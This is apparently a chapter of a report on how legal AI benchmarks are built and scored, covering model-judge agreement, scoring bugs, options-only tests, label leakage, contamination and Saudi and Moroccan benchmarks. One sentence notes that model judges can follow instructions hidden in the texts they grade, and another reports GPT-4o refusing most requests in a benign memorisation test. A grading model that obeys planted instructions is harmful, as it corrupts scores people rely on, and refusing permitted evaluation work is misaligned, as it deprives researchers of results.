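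The German study *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely models agreed with experts on individual marks. In it, 27 models graded law students' solutions on the German scale of 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. There were 16 solutions to a public-law case about a city's ban on feeding pigeons and 71 to a criminal-law case about a road accident and its aftermath. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. Like alpha, it is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and it penalises large differences much more than small ones.

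GPT-5 agreed best with the experts, but only when it had enough guidance:

| What GPT-5 received besides the case and the student's solution | Public law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 0.576 | 0.309 |
| Detailed instructions and a sample solution | 0.793 | 0.392 |
| Detailed instructions and a rubric | 0.846 | 0.557 |
| All three | 0.911 | 0.599 |

The rubric helped more than the sample solution, although the solution was more detailed. A sample solution describes a perfect answer, but a grader also needs to know how many points each part is worth. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, similarly concludes that a task-specific rubric does the most to improve agreement between automatic and human marks.

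The public-law figure of 0.911 equals the best agreement between human graders on the same solutions. Even so, a third of GPT-5's public-law marks differed from the instructor's by at least two points, as did 58 percent of its criminal-law marks. If errors of that size cancel out, they matter less for an average over hundreds of answers than for a student close to the pass mark.

Criminal law may not be harder to grade in general. The criminal-law students wrote at home over several months, and their solutions were more than four times as long as the public-law ones, which students wrote in five hours. A different expert also wrote the criminal-law rubric afterwards. Each field has only one case, and Al Zubaer and colleagues call the public-law result preliminary because it rests on 16 solutions.

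Replacing a judge with a newer version can also make the marking worse. With the same full guidance, GPT-5.1 reached only 0.361 in public law and 0.086 in criminal law. A team that changes its judge therefore has to test it against human marks again. Combining judges can help. In public law, the median mark of three large open-weight models reached 0.881, compared with 0.790 for the best of the three alone.

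Model judges can also disagree with official examiners. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reports that no model passed the written part of the Polish procurement examination, and that the model judge's assessments often differed from the examining committee's. *SoK* lists other known faults, including that judges can give different marks on different runs, score long answers higher and follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading.

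### Model judges in low-resource languages

A model judge that marks reliably in Greek or German may not do so in Nepali. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* started from 650 computational-linguistics papers that mention model judges. Only 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human marks or other reference answers in at least one language, two checked only its consistency, and eight didn't check it at all.

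The figure of 23 is less reassuring than it looks because some of those teams checked the judge only where checking was easy. One team built a judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight teams that made no check were judging low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. The survey also found that 26 of the 33 papers used a GPT model as a judge and 15 relied on a single family of models, so many results may share the same biases.

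Fu and Liu, whose study the survey covers, tested model judges in 25 languages and found an average agreement of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Larger models and multilingual training did not directly improve agreement. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when human graders disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet. The survey covers papers published by November 2025, so newer judges may do better, but that needs testing in each language.

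A judge that is more generous in one language could hide a real gap between languages. If a model's Nepali answers deserve 5 out of 10 and its English answers deserve 7, a judge that adds two points to every Nepali answer will give both the same score. A judge that fails to understand correct Nepali answers would make the gap look larger than it is.

The survey's main recommendation is to have people mark at least a sample of answers in the target language, and to report who the markers were and how well the judge agreed with them. For a legal benchmark, the markers need to know the local law as well as the language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) adds that the wording of the judge's instructions needs testing in each language.

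### When software misreads an answer

Scoring can create a false gap between languages even when the answer is a single word. One task in *Multi-Legal-Bench* is to identify what kind of decision a Czech court issued. One possible answer is *usnesení*, a procedural resolution. Ovcharov's earlier scoring program listed this label without its accent, as "usneseni", and rejected any reply with the correct spelling, which five of the seven models used.

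The program understated Czech accuracy by up to 90 points. Reported scores ranged from 0.3 to 74.8 percent before the correction and from 69.8 to 93.1 percent after it. The French version of the task had the same fault, which changed two models' scores by up to 9 points.

The error had also produced several false findings, which Ovcharov retracted. After the correction, Nemotron Super 3 was no longer the clear leader on the Czech task. Another retracted finding was that models could not understand the Czech labels without examples, which was based on an apparent 35.8-point rise in accuracy when models were given three solved examples. The examples had probably just shown the models which spelling the program accepted. With correct scoring, they lowered accuracy by 1.9 points.

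The score of 0.3 percent should have been a warning, because always giving the most common answer would have scored 50 percent on this task. A score near zero is more likely to come from a formatting problem than from a lack of knowledge. Reading a few dozen of the rejected replies would have revealed the cause.

The corrected program ignores capitalization, accents and surrounding punctuation, then looks for a permitted label within the reply. It still reads only the first line. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave multi-line replies to 370 of the 666 Czech questions, so its score still partly reflects its formatting. Ignoring accents can also introduce errors if two labels differ only by an accent, so builders need to check their labels first.

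Benchmark builders also have to decide how to handle replies that the software can't read. Bahaj and Ghogho ask the model again and count the answer as wrong if that fails. In *GPBam* (2026), a German public-law benchmark, the unreadable replies come from the model judge, and the software leaves the affected essays out of the average. Leaving them out is fairer to the model that wrote them, but it can distort the average if the judge fails more often on long or weak essays. Publishing the number of unreadable replies for each language would let readers see whether they could explain a gap in scores between languages.

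## Checking that a correct answer shows knowledge of the law

A model can pick the right answer without knowledge of the law that the question is meant to test. The options may reveal the answer, the document in the prompt may contain it, or the training data may have included the question and its answer. Researchers can test for each of these problems, but few papers on legal benchmarks report the results.

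Much of the evidence from languages other than English comes from one author, Ovcharov, who built UA-JudgeExam, UA-Legal-Bench and Multi-Legal-Bench. Ovcharov has had to correct some earlier results, including those affected by the Czech accents. Other teams have found similar faults, but mostly in English-language tests and often in subjects other than law.

### Hiding the question

An options-only test shows a model the answer options without the question. With four options, the chance level is 25 percent.

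*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) runs this test on UA-JudgeExam, which has 11,990 questions, each with four options and an official answer. The questions come from a bank that Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges published in July 2024 for people applying to become appeal court judges.

One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. Two of the options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". The first is correct and uses the Civil Code's phrase. The second replaces "minor" with a similar-looking Ukrainian word that makes no legal sense. A model that knows the code's wording can therefore choose between them without seeing the question.

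Given only the answer options, without the question, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, picked the right one 38.3 percent of the time. Always choosing the option with the most words scored 30.1 percent. Searching 280,059 Ukrainian legal texts for the opening words of each option scored 12.8 percent, because the search usually found several of the options or none. Haiku's score therefore doesn't come mainly from picking long options or recognizing direct quotations.

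### A filter built with one model

The obvious repair is to remove the questions that a model can answer blind. Ovcharov used Haiku 4.5 as the filter:

1. Show Haiku the four options without the question and ask for one letter.
2. Do this eight times, with the options in a random order each time.
3. Count the correct picks. Someone guessing would get five or more out of eight only 2.7 percent of the time.
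4. Reject the question if Haiku gets five or more right, or if fewer than six of its eight replies contain a readable letter.
5. Keep the rest.

Haiku answered 1,419 questions correctly all eight times, whereas guessing would be expected to produce fewer than one. The filter kept 8,128 questions, or 67.8 percent of the bank. Haiku scored 20.4 percent on these without seeing the question, so the set appeared free of questions it could reliably answer that way.

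GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model that Ovcharov tested in August 2026, scored 51.5 percent on 8,128 questions without seeing the question text. With the text, it scored 95.8 percent on a sample of 400. Because the model could get many answers right without reading the question, its correct answers don't necessarily show knowledge of the law.

The filter failed because it removes only questions where Haiku can recognise the right option. Suppose the right option in a Norland question uses a term from the Tenancy Act that Haiku hasn't learned. Haiku has to guess, so the question stays in the set, and a model that has learned the term can still pick the right option by recognising it.

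The filter also makes the remaining questions look cleaner than they are. It removes questions that Haiku gets right and leaves many on which Haiku tends to choose a particular wrong option, which explains the score below 25 percent. Models with similar tendencies make the same mistakes. Most other models chose the same option as Haiku 42 to 53 percent of the time, compared with only 35 percent for GPT-5.6.

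An independent study, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), found the same weakness in GoldenSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Another team had selected GoldenSwag's questions from an older test, partly to prevent models from answering without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose from the answer options alone, and it scored 93 percent on GoldenSwag and 87 percent on the unfiltered older test. The same method scored 39 percent on MMLU, a general test in English, where chance is 25 percent.

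Ovcharov also tried replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, so that every option stated real law. On 197 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's blind score fell from 38.6 to 16.8 percent, so the repair seems to have removed most of the leak for Sonnet. Ovcharov calls the new set just as exploitable, because someone could avoid whatever Sonnet picks, but choosing at random among the other three options would score only 27.7 percent. The repair still needs testing on stronger models.

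### Correcting for position habit

Some models favour one position, such as option A, regardless of what the options contain. This preference can raise a blind score if the right answers aren't evenly spread across positions. In the filtered Ukrainian set, the right answer is A for 29.0 percent of questions, B for 24.5, C for 24.1 and D for 22.3.

To find what a habit earns, multiply the share of the model's picks in each position by the share of right answers there, then add the results. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, picks A on 92 percent of questions, C on 7 percent and D on 1 percent:

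0.92 × 0.290 + 0 × 0.245 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223 ≈ 0.286

With unrounded shares, the result is 28.7 percent. Llama's blind score was 29.2 percent, so its habit accounts for all but half a point.

| Model | Score without the question | Expected from position habit | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
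| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 24.2% | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

The last column uses unrounded figures. Without the correction, Llama would appear to learn more from the options than DeepSeek R1 does.

Another method is to put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its four scores must add up to 100 percent, because each score is how often it picks that position. Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2 percent with the right answer at A and 65.0 percent with it at D, so it strongly favours D. But its four scores added up to 142.7 percent, so it was also using the content of the options. GPT-5.6's scores added up to 200.9 percent, an average of about 50 percent per position.

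GPT-5.6's blind score also stayed between 46 and 52 percent when Ovcharov reworded the prompt in several ways. K. Indahl independently reran two of the models and, according to Ovcharov, also found that individual answers changed between runs while the total scores stayed nearly the same.

### When blind answers reflect legal knowledge

A good options-only score doesn't always mean a question is bad. For *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read 180 explanations that models wrote while answering school science questions without seeing the questions themselves. The models sometimes relied on superficial clues, such as picking the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed what the question was. When a model guessed the question and then chose correctly, its guess matched the real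 question 83 percent of the time. The explanations may not show how the models actually chose, but they fit the results.

This objection applies to the Ukrainian test too. A model that recognises "minor everyday transactions" knows something about the Civil Code, so GPT-5.6's blind score is not evidence that it is ignorant of Ukrainian law. The score is evidence that many of the questions don't test whether a model can find the rule that fits a problem. A model advising a tenant would have to find that rule without being given four options, one of them in the words of the statute.

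GPT-5.6 clearly uses the question when it has one. On the same 400 questions, including the question raised its score by 43 points. Ovcharov did not test how well Ukrainian lawyers do with only the options, which would be a useful comparison.

### Options that reveal nothing

*LEXam* (2025), the Swiss law exam benchmark, uses answer options that reveal little without the question. A typical option is "i and iii", which refers to numbered statements in the question, and none is longer than 33 characters. Without seeing the question, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each scored 22.8 percent on its 1,655 four-option questions, close to the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

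The Norland team could use the same format:

- Statement i: The tenant has 15 days to contest the notice.
- Statement ii: The period starts on the date written on the notice.
- Statement iii: The landlord may not shorten the period.
- Options: (A) i and ii (B) i and iii (C) ii and iii (D) all three

The answer is B if Norland law forbids landlords from shortening the period. If the statements are hidden, the option "i and iii" contains no law for a model to recognise.

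Removing the answer options also works. Chandak and colleagues have the model write its own answer, then use a second model to check whether it matches the reference answer. This suits questions with one short answer, such as "15 days", but not questions like "Which of these statements is correct?", which make no sense without the options.

### When the document contains the answer

Label leakage occurs when the text that the model reads contains the expected answer. Benchmarks built from court registers are particularly at risk of it, because the registers' labels often repeat words in the decisions.

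One task in Multi-Legal-Bench is to decide whether a Dutch document is a court's judgment (*uitspraak*) or an opinion by the Procurator General, who advises the Supreme Court (*conclusie*). The opinions come with a line containing the word "Conclusie". Ovcharov wrote a keyword scan that looks for the permitted labels in the first 1,500 characters and gives the most common label if it finds none. Without a language model, this scan was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for always giving the same label. It also scored 84 percent on identifying the type of French court and 66 percent on the form of Polish judgments, where always giving one label would score 33 percent.

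A scan shows that the answer is in the text, but not whether a model relies on it. To test this, Ovcharov masked the label names, including their different grammatical forms, and reran the same models on the same documents.

| System | Dutch, labels visible | Dutch, labels masked | Polish, labels visible | Polish, labels masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword scan | 96.5% | 51.2% | 66.5% | 33.2% |
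| Qwen3 32B | 99.8% | 52.3% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100.0% | 84.4% | 71.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 95.0% | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| Nova Pro | 99.4% | 99.1% | 70.2% | 63.9% |

Qwen3 32B lost almost 48 points on the Dutch task, the largest drop for any model, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 0.1. Eight of the nine models each lost more accuracy than chance would explain on most of the six tasks where the scan beat always giving one label. Sonnet 5 had only one such loss, of 4.2 points.

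A high score after masking doesn't prove legal skill, because other clues may remain. In the Dutch documents, the name of the Procurator General's office was still visible, which could give away the answer because only that office writes these opinions. A successful scan also doesn't prove that models depend on the label. On the French court task, masking lowered the median model's score by only 1.1 points.

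Visible labels can also hide differences between models. On the Dutch task, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.6 points with the labels visible and 47.6 with them masked. Qwen3 235B led at classifying French judgments and Mistral Large 3 at classifying Lithuanian cases, but Sonnet 5 beat both once Ovcharov masked the labels.

Some leaks are easy to fix. Every Lithuanian document had a website header that stated the type of case, and removing it cut the scan's score from 75 to 49 percent.

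Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), a Cambridge-led team, found a subtler leak in decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, they trained models to predict from summaries of the facts whether a worker's claim succeeded. The summaries came from judgments, which the judges wrote after deciding the case, so they could contain phrases that hinted at the outcome, such as "claimant failed to".

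A language model flagged 200 of 5,000 three-word phrases in the summaries as clues to the outcome. A simple classifier that saw only those 200 had a macro-F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.62 for one that saw all 5,000. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the possible outcomes, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones. Law PhD students who read the same summaries scored about 0.51. But the classifier still scored 0.62 when it was retrained without the 200 phrases, so although they were enough for a fairly good prediction, it did not need them.

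The list of clues is rough. Two legal reviewers checked 30 phrases, and the language model agreed with one reviewer on 67 percent of them and with the other on 53 percent. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", describes a common type of wage claim, so a worker could have used it before the hearing.

### How UA-Legal-Bench gets its labels

UA-Legal-Bench is the Ukrainian companion to Multi-Legal-Bench. Ovcharov built its five tasks from 2,000 decisions from 2024, with 500 each from civil, criminal, commercial and administrative cases.

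| Task | Decisions | Source of the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the type of case | 2,000 | Register field |
| Identify the form of the judgment | 2,000 | Register field |
| Predict the outcome from the facts alone | 800 | A program that reads the ruling |
| List the legal provisions cited | 1,794 | A program that finds citations in the text |
| Identify the subject, from 22 categories | 1,871 | Keyword rules that group the register's 4,106 categories |

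Some of the benchmark's answers may be wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 50 decisions for each of two tasks, it agreed with the benchmark on 70 percent of the outcomes and 58 percent of the subjects. Sonnet may have made some of the errors, so a Ukrainian lawyer would need to settle the disagreements.

The outcome task also rewards giving the same answer every time, because the court granted the claim in 61 percent of cases. Nemotron Super 3 had the highest accuracy, at 62.3 percent, but its macro-F1, which gives each type of outcome equal weight, was only 22.7 percent. It correctly labelled 97 percent of the granted claims and none of the guilty verdicts. Nova Pro correctly labelled 86 percent of the guilty verdicts, and its macro-F1 was 39.4 percent, or 43.8 percent with three solved examples in the prompt.

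All seven larger models correctly identified the type of case at least 96 percent of the time. A commercial court's name at the top of a decision could reveal the type. Ovcharov's masking test covered the other five countries but not Ukraine, so it is unclear how much the name helps the models.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. The UA-JudgeExam questions and answers have been online since July 2024, so newer models may have trained on them. Because developers rarely publish their training data, researchers usually have to look for indirect signs of contamination.

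One way to check whether a model has already seen a question is to hide a wrong option and ask the model to reproduce it. A model may be able to work out the right answer from the law, but the wrong option was made up by an examiner. A model could easily guess a short option such as "30 days", but an exact copy of a full sentence with an unusual mistake suggests that it has seen the question.

Ovcharov tried this with 406 Ukrainian questions whose hidden option had at least 20 characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6 percent of the options almost word for word, compared with 6.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 1.0 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is a control because its training data reportedly end in October 2023, before the question bank came out. But it refused 81 percent of the requests, and when it did answer, it reproduced 5.1 percent of the options. That is only about four options, but it suggests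 that a model can sometimes guess even a long one, so the two newer models' results are weak evidence of contamination.

Those models were also no better at answering blind when they could reproduce the hidden option. The estimates have margins of error of almost 20 points either way, so memorisation could still explain part of the blind scores.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) used the same method on 513 MMLU questions and six older models. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14.2 percent of the time. The paper's headline figure of 72.5 percent is a poor estimate of memorisation because it also counts questions where a model filled in one missing word, which the model may have guessed from the rest of the sentence.

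GPT-4o also reworded questions to describe important people or things indirectly. Average accuracy on law questions fell from 63.5 to 43.7 percent, though there were only about 17 of them. The models may have memorised the original wording, or the new versions may have been harder to understand.

Changing the facts or the rule is a stronger test, because a memorised answer may then be wrong. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues did this with American tax cases in *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), giving the models the relevant statutes each time. On 100 yes-or-no cases that need arithmetic, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99 percent with the original figures, 86 percent with new figures in the facts, 84 percent with new figures in the rules and 75 percent with both. GPT-4.1, which showed fewer signs of having seen the cases, rose from 80 to 84 percent with both changes.

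That pattern fits memorisation, but the new cases may also be harder, because the tax amounts in their false statements are only about 1 to 5 percent away from the correct amount. Nine of the 12 models scored between 83 and 86 percent with the new facts, and scores this similar could also mean that some of the new items are faulty.

The Norland team could run a similar test by giving the model an invented version of section 12 with a 20-day period. A model that still answers "15 days" isn't using the text it was given.

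Researchers also compare older material with newer material that a model can't have seen. In Multi-Legal-Bench, all nine models were slightly less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023. Two of the models had finished training before 2025, but their scores fell no more than the others', so the results show no clear sign of memorisation. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) found that Qwen3.8-27B, before any legal training, did no better on the oldest Japanese bar exam papers it tested than on newer ones. But repeated runs of the same system on one exam paper differed by 10 to 16 points out of 175, which is enough to hide a small advantage on the older ones.

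Such results can't rule out contamination. *Test of Time* (2025) found no general drop in scores after models' training cutoffs on questions that a language model had generated from scientific papers, and concluded that whether scores drop depends partly on how researchers write the questions. Mahadi and colleagues found no exact copies of Bangladeshi exam questions in the material they used for extra training, but that check doesn't cover the data the original models were trained on.

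A model can also score higher because it trained on a version of the test in another language, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that the usual checks can miss this. Searching for the English wording is therefore not enough when a benchmark exists in several languages.

The safest remedy is to write new questions and keep them private until after the test. Before their grading experiment, Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three Thai examiners write new questions and answers, so no model could have trained on them, but there were only three questions in total. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used a language model to generate questions on finance and machine learning. Three leading models reproduced hidden answer options much less often for these questions than for those from public benchmarks.

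### Effects on comparisons between countries

These faults can create or reverse a gap between countries' scores. Qwen3 32B scored 33 points higher on Dutch judgments than on Polish ones with the labels visible, but five points lower with them masked, although the languages and the law hadn't changed. Even the masked scores aren't directly comparable, because the Dutch task has two possible answers and the Polish one has three.

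GPT-5.6 scored 95.8 percent on the Ukrainian sample and 80.8 percent on LEXam's four-option questions, but this gap doesn't show that it knows Ukrainian law better than Swiss law. When it saw only the answer options, without the questions, it scored 51.5 percent on the Ukrainian sample and no better than chance on LEXam. The exams may also differ in difficulty.

A register's filing system can make one country's task look unusually hard. In the French task on judgment forms, 165 of the 787 documents had the label "other", although many were ordinary judgments of France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. No model got more than 2.4 percent of those 165 right. Excluding them raised the range of the models' scores from 54 to 78 percent to 69 to 98 percent.

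A comparison of French and Dutch scores for identifying a decision's subject is also partly a comparison of different kinds of court. Appeal courts supplied 89 percent of the French decisions for this task, while first-instance courts supplied 70 percent of the Dutch ones. Models were 13 points less accurate on Dutch appeal decisions than on Dutch first-instance ones.

### What a benchmark should publish

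| Check | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Options-only test | Scores without the question for several strong models from different companies, after subtracting position habit |
| Simple baselines | Scores for always giving the most common answer, for choosing the longest option and for a keyword scan |
| Masking | Scores with the label names removed, for both weaker and stronger models |
| Label check | The share of a random sample of answers that a local lawyer confirms |
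| Contamination | The date when the questions and answers went online, the models' training cutoffs, and scores on new or altered questions |
| Comparison between countries | The number of possible answers, how common each one is, and the mix of courts |
| Replies | Every model's full replies, so that others can score them again |

The simple baselines take almost no effort to run, and an options-only test needs one extra run per model. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags a question only when at least two of three strong models can answer it from the options alone, because results from a single model were noisy. The test needs repeating when stronger models come out, since they may be able to answer questions this way that today's models can't.

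Writing new questions takes the most work, and with only 100 of them, a slightly lower score than on the published questions wouldn't be enough to show that a model had memorised the published ones.

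## Arabic benchmarks and what models scored on them

ArabLegalEval and ALARB test Saudi law, MizanQA tests Moroccan law, and several other benchmarks test the classical Islamic law that both countries draw on. The published scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### Two countries' laws in one language

Saudi Arabia and Morocco both publish their laws in Modern Standard Arabic and base family law largely on Islamic jurisprudence. Different schools of that jurisprudence can reach different rulings from the same religious texts. Saudi courts have traditionally followed the Hanbali school, while Morocco follows the Maliki. Bahaj and Ghogho describe Moroccan law as a blend of Maliki jurisprudence, custom, and French and international influences, and say it uses terms that rarely appear in standard Arabic text.

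Moroccan and Saudi law differ enough that a model's score on one country's benchmark is weak evidence of how well it knows the other's law. Under Morocco's 2004 Family Code, a husband who wants to divorce has to ask a court for permission to have the divorce recorded. In Saudi Arabia, a court may instead have to decide whether a husband's words have already ended the marriage. Contract law differs even more. Morocco has had a written code since 1913, when it was a French protectorate, but Saudi Arabia adopted its first civil code only in 2023.

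ArabicMMLU, a general test, includes 314 law questions from school exams in Arabic-speaking countries. Hijazi and colleagues also cite a legal question-answering system for Palestinian cooperatives.

### Generated questions on Saudi regulations

For the native part of ArabLegalEval, Hijazi and colleagues collected regulations and circulars from the websites of the Saudi Ministry of Justice and the Board of Experts, a government legal body. They then had language models write multiple-choice questions from the Ministry's documents. Legal experts compared three ways of prompting the models and preferred the one that included three similar ArabicMMLU questions as examples.

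One of the resulting questions is who attends a juvenile's trial if neither the juvenile nor the guardian can be there. The answer is a representative of the juvenile home, and the wrong options are a lawyer, a friend and a relative.

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each wrote some of the questions so that no model would have to answer its own. GPT-4 then checked about 12,000 questions against six criteria, such as whether every wrong option was really wrong, and 10,583 passed. GPT-4o, which is closely related to GPT-4, answered only Claude's 5,039 questions, but the separation was incomplete because GPT-4 had filtered those too. The other models answered both models' questions, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with GPT-4o's.

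GPT-4 rejected about 12 percent of the Saudi questions, while the reviewers in Prior and colleagues' German study rejected 55 percent. The German questions were about amendments and may have been harder to write, but the difference suggests that a lawyer would have removed more of the Saudi ones. Legal experts who answered a sample of the Saudi questions matched the answer key 90 percent of the time.

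| Model | Saudi questions, no examples | Saudi questions, with solved examples | ArabicMMLU law, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 79.1% | 68.2% |
| Command R | 68.1% | 71.4% | 56.9% |
| Command R+ | 68.1% | 71.4% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.2% | 71.2% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68.2% | 71.5% | 56.6% |

The last four models have between 8 billion and 104 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger models usually know more, so a tie would normally suggest that the questions don't distinguish well between models. But the four also nearly tied on ArabicMMLU's human-written law questions, and all scored exactly 65.1 percent on its political science questions.

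The models that tied on the multiple-choice questions got different scores on ArabLegalEval's translated tasks. On consumer contracts, Llama 3 70B scored 86 percent and Llama 3 8B scored 65 percent when given one solved example. The ties therefore look more like a fault in the multiple-choice set-up, such as one model answering under several names, though the published scores aren't enough to confirm this. Someone would have to rerun the test to find out how well its questions distinguish between models.

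The open-ended part is much smaller. The team collected 1,358 questions and answers, mostly from official FAQ pages, and kept 79 that cited specific articles and that legal experts had checked. GPT-4 rated each reply from 0 to 5 for similarity to the official answer.

All the models did much better when the prompt included the relevant article, but Hijazi and colleagues acknowledge that the article often contained the answer. One question asks what a foreign law firm pays for a licence, and the supplied article gives the fee as 2,000 riyals.

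### Predicting commercial verdicts

ALARB uses real Saudi judgments instead of generated questions. Abu Shairah and colleagues divided each commercial case into the facts, the court's reasoning, the verdict and the articles of law cited. In 1,329 test cases, models read some of these parts and wrote a verdict, which GPT-4o graded as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

| Model | Correct from facts alone | Correct from facts and cited articles | Correct from facts and court's reasoning |
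|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.7% | 46.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31.5% | 44.6% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.8% | 29.6% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained on ALARB | 37.3% | 45.3% | 65.9% |

Training on other ALARB cases brought Gemma almost level with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When given only the facts of a case, Gemma's share of correct verdicts rose by 21.5 points but its share of incorrect verdicts fell by only 8.3, so most of the gain came from a drop in partially correct verdicts. According to Abu Shairah and colleagues, the partially correct grade mostly reflects minor differences in style and expression. Gemma may therefore have learned as much about how Saudi courts word their verdicts as about how they reach them.

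Strict grading may also explain the scores in the last column. GPT-4o, when given the court's own reasoning, wrote a fully correct verdict 65.7 percent of the time but an incorrect one only 2.7 percent. The researchers attribute the modest scores to the courts' dense language, but a grader that marks down differences in wording would produce the same pattern. GPT-4o also graded its own verdicts, which could have raised its scores.

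The plaintiff won 62 percent of the cases, the defendant won 5 percent, and the court dismissed the rest, so a model that always sided with the plaintiff would often pick the right winner. It would still have to get the amount right. As in the British employment cases, the facts come from the finished judgment and may contain hints about the outcome.

The researchers also prompted Gemma to reason in English on a sample of 100 cases and supplied the facts and articles. It got 39 percent fully correct, compared with 29.6 percent in Arabic on the full test set. With only 100 cases, the margin of error is almost 10 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

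In another ALARB task, models choose which of four articles the court cited. GPT-4o got 90 percent right when the wrong options were random articles from the same statute, but 77 percent when they were the articles closest in meaning to the right one. AceGPT-v2 8B, a model focused on Arabic, fell from 82 to 53 percent.

These scores are a poor measure of how well models know contract or company law, because 94 percent of the citations in ALARB, by the researchers' count, are to three laws on evidence and court procedure.

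### Finding Saudi articles from a court narrative

Abu Shairah and colleagues first tried to find the relevant articles by searching all eight statutes with the facts of each case. The results were extremely poor, so they used a multiple-choice task in ALARB instead.

*Statutory Article Retrieval from Arabic Judicial Narratives* (Shibli, Alhothali and Alharigy, October 2026) studies this search problem with 200 synthetic cases about whether a divorce had taken place. A program reads the facts, which average 265 words, and searches 252 articles of the Saudi Family Law and 129 of the Law of Evidence.

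Each case's score depends on the position of the first correct article. It is 1 if that article comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and 0 if no correct article is in the first ten. The final score is the average over all cases. The researchers searched each law separately.

| Search method | Family Law | Law of Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.412 | 0.048 |
| Comparing texts by meaning (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) | 0.850 | 0.087 |
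| Both combined | 0.744 | 0.207 |
| Identifying the legal issues first | 0.864 | 0.696 |

Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 0.849 when the researchers searched both laws together, but this combined score did not show that it had failed on evidence law. A story about a broken marriage has much in common with the family-law articles but may never mention a rule of evidence.

In the last method, Gemini 3.6 Flash reads the story and lists the disputed issues. For each issue, it writes a sentence in the style of a statute, a few legal keywords, and a guess at the right chapter. The program then runs a keyword search for each of these and merges the results.

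This greatly improved the search for evidence articles, but it still missed some. In one case that depended on WhatsApp messages, searching with the story itself didn't return the article on digital evidence in the first 50 results. The new method ranked it 28th, which is too low to help a chatbot that reads only the first ten.

Shibli and colleagues caution that Gemini may have memorized the published statutes, so the gain may not come only from splitting the story into issues. The Family Law scores may also overstate how well the top-scoring methods work, because all 200 cases concern the same kind of dispute and a program could score well by returning the same few divorce articles each time.

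### Moroccan exam questions

Bahaj and Ghogho collected MizanQA's 1,776 questions from public exams and question banks. A legal expert first discarded the many documents that relied on outdated law. Text copied from the Arabic PDFs was usually unreadable, so the team turned the pages into images and had Gemini 2.0 Flash transcribe them. Volunteers then checked the questions, options and answers against the originals. This catches transcription errors but not mistakes in the original answer keys.

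Strict accuracy ranged from 15.3 percent for ALLaM-2 7B, a small Arabic-focused model, to 42.1 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models' confidence poorly predicted whether they were right. Their calibration error for whole selections ranged from 29 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 62 for Llama 4 Scout.

Some of the lost marks may have more to do with the question format than with legal knowledge. In the paper's sample question, about officials accused of a crime, the only accepted answer is the sixth option, "All the answers are correct". A model that selected the five true statements instead would get zero. Scores also fell as the number of options rose.

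Almost half of the questions (847) are on criminal law, so it strongly affects the overall score. Bahaj and Ghogho report that models tended to do worse on criminal law and the Family Code. They suggest these fields are harder because both combine Islamic jurisprudence with modern human-rights norms. The strict-accuracy scores for family questions don't fit that explanation well.

| Model | All 1,776 questions | "Family Code", 38 questions | "Family Law", 66 questions |
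|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.1% | 55.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36.8% | 42.1% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.3% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
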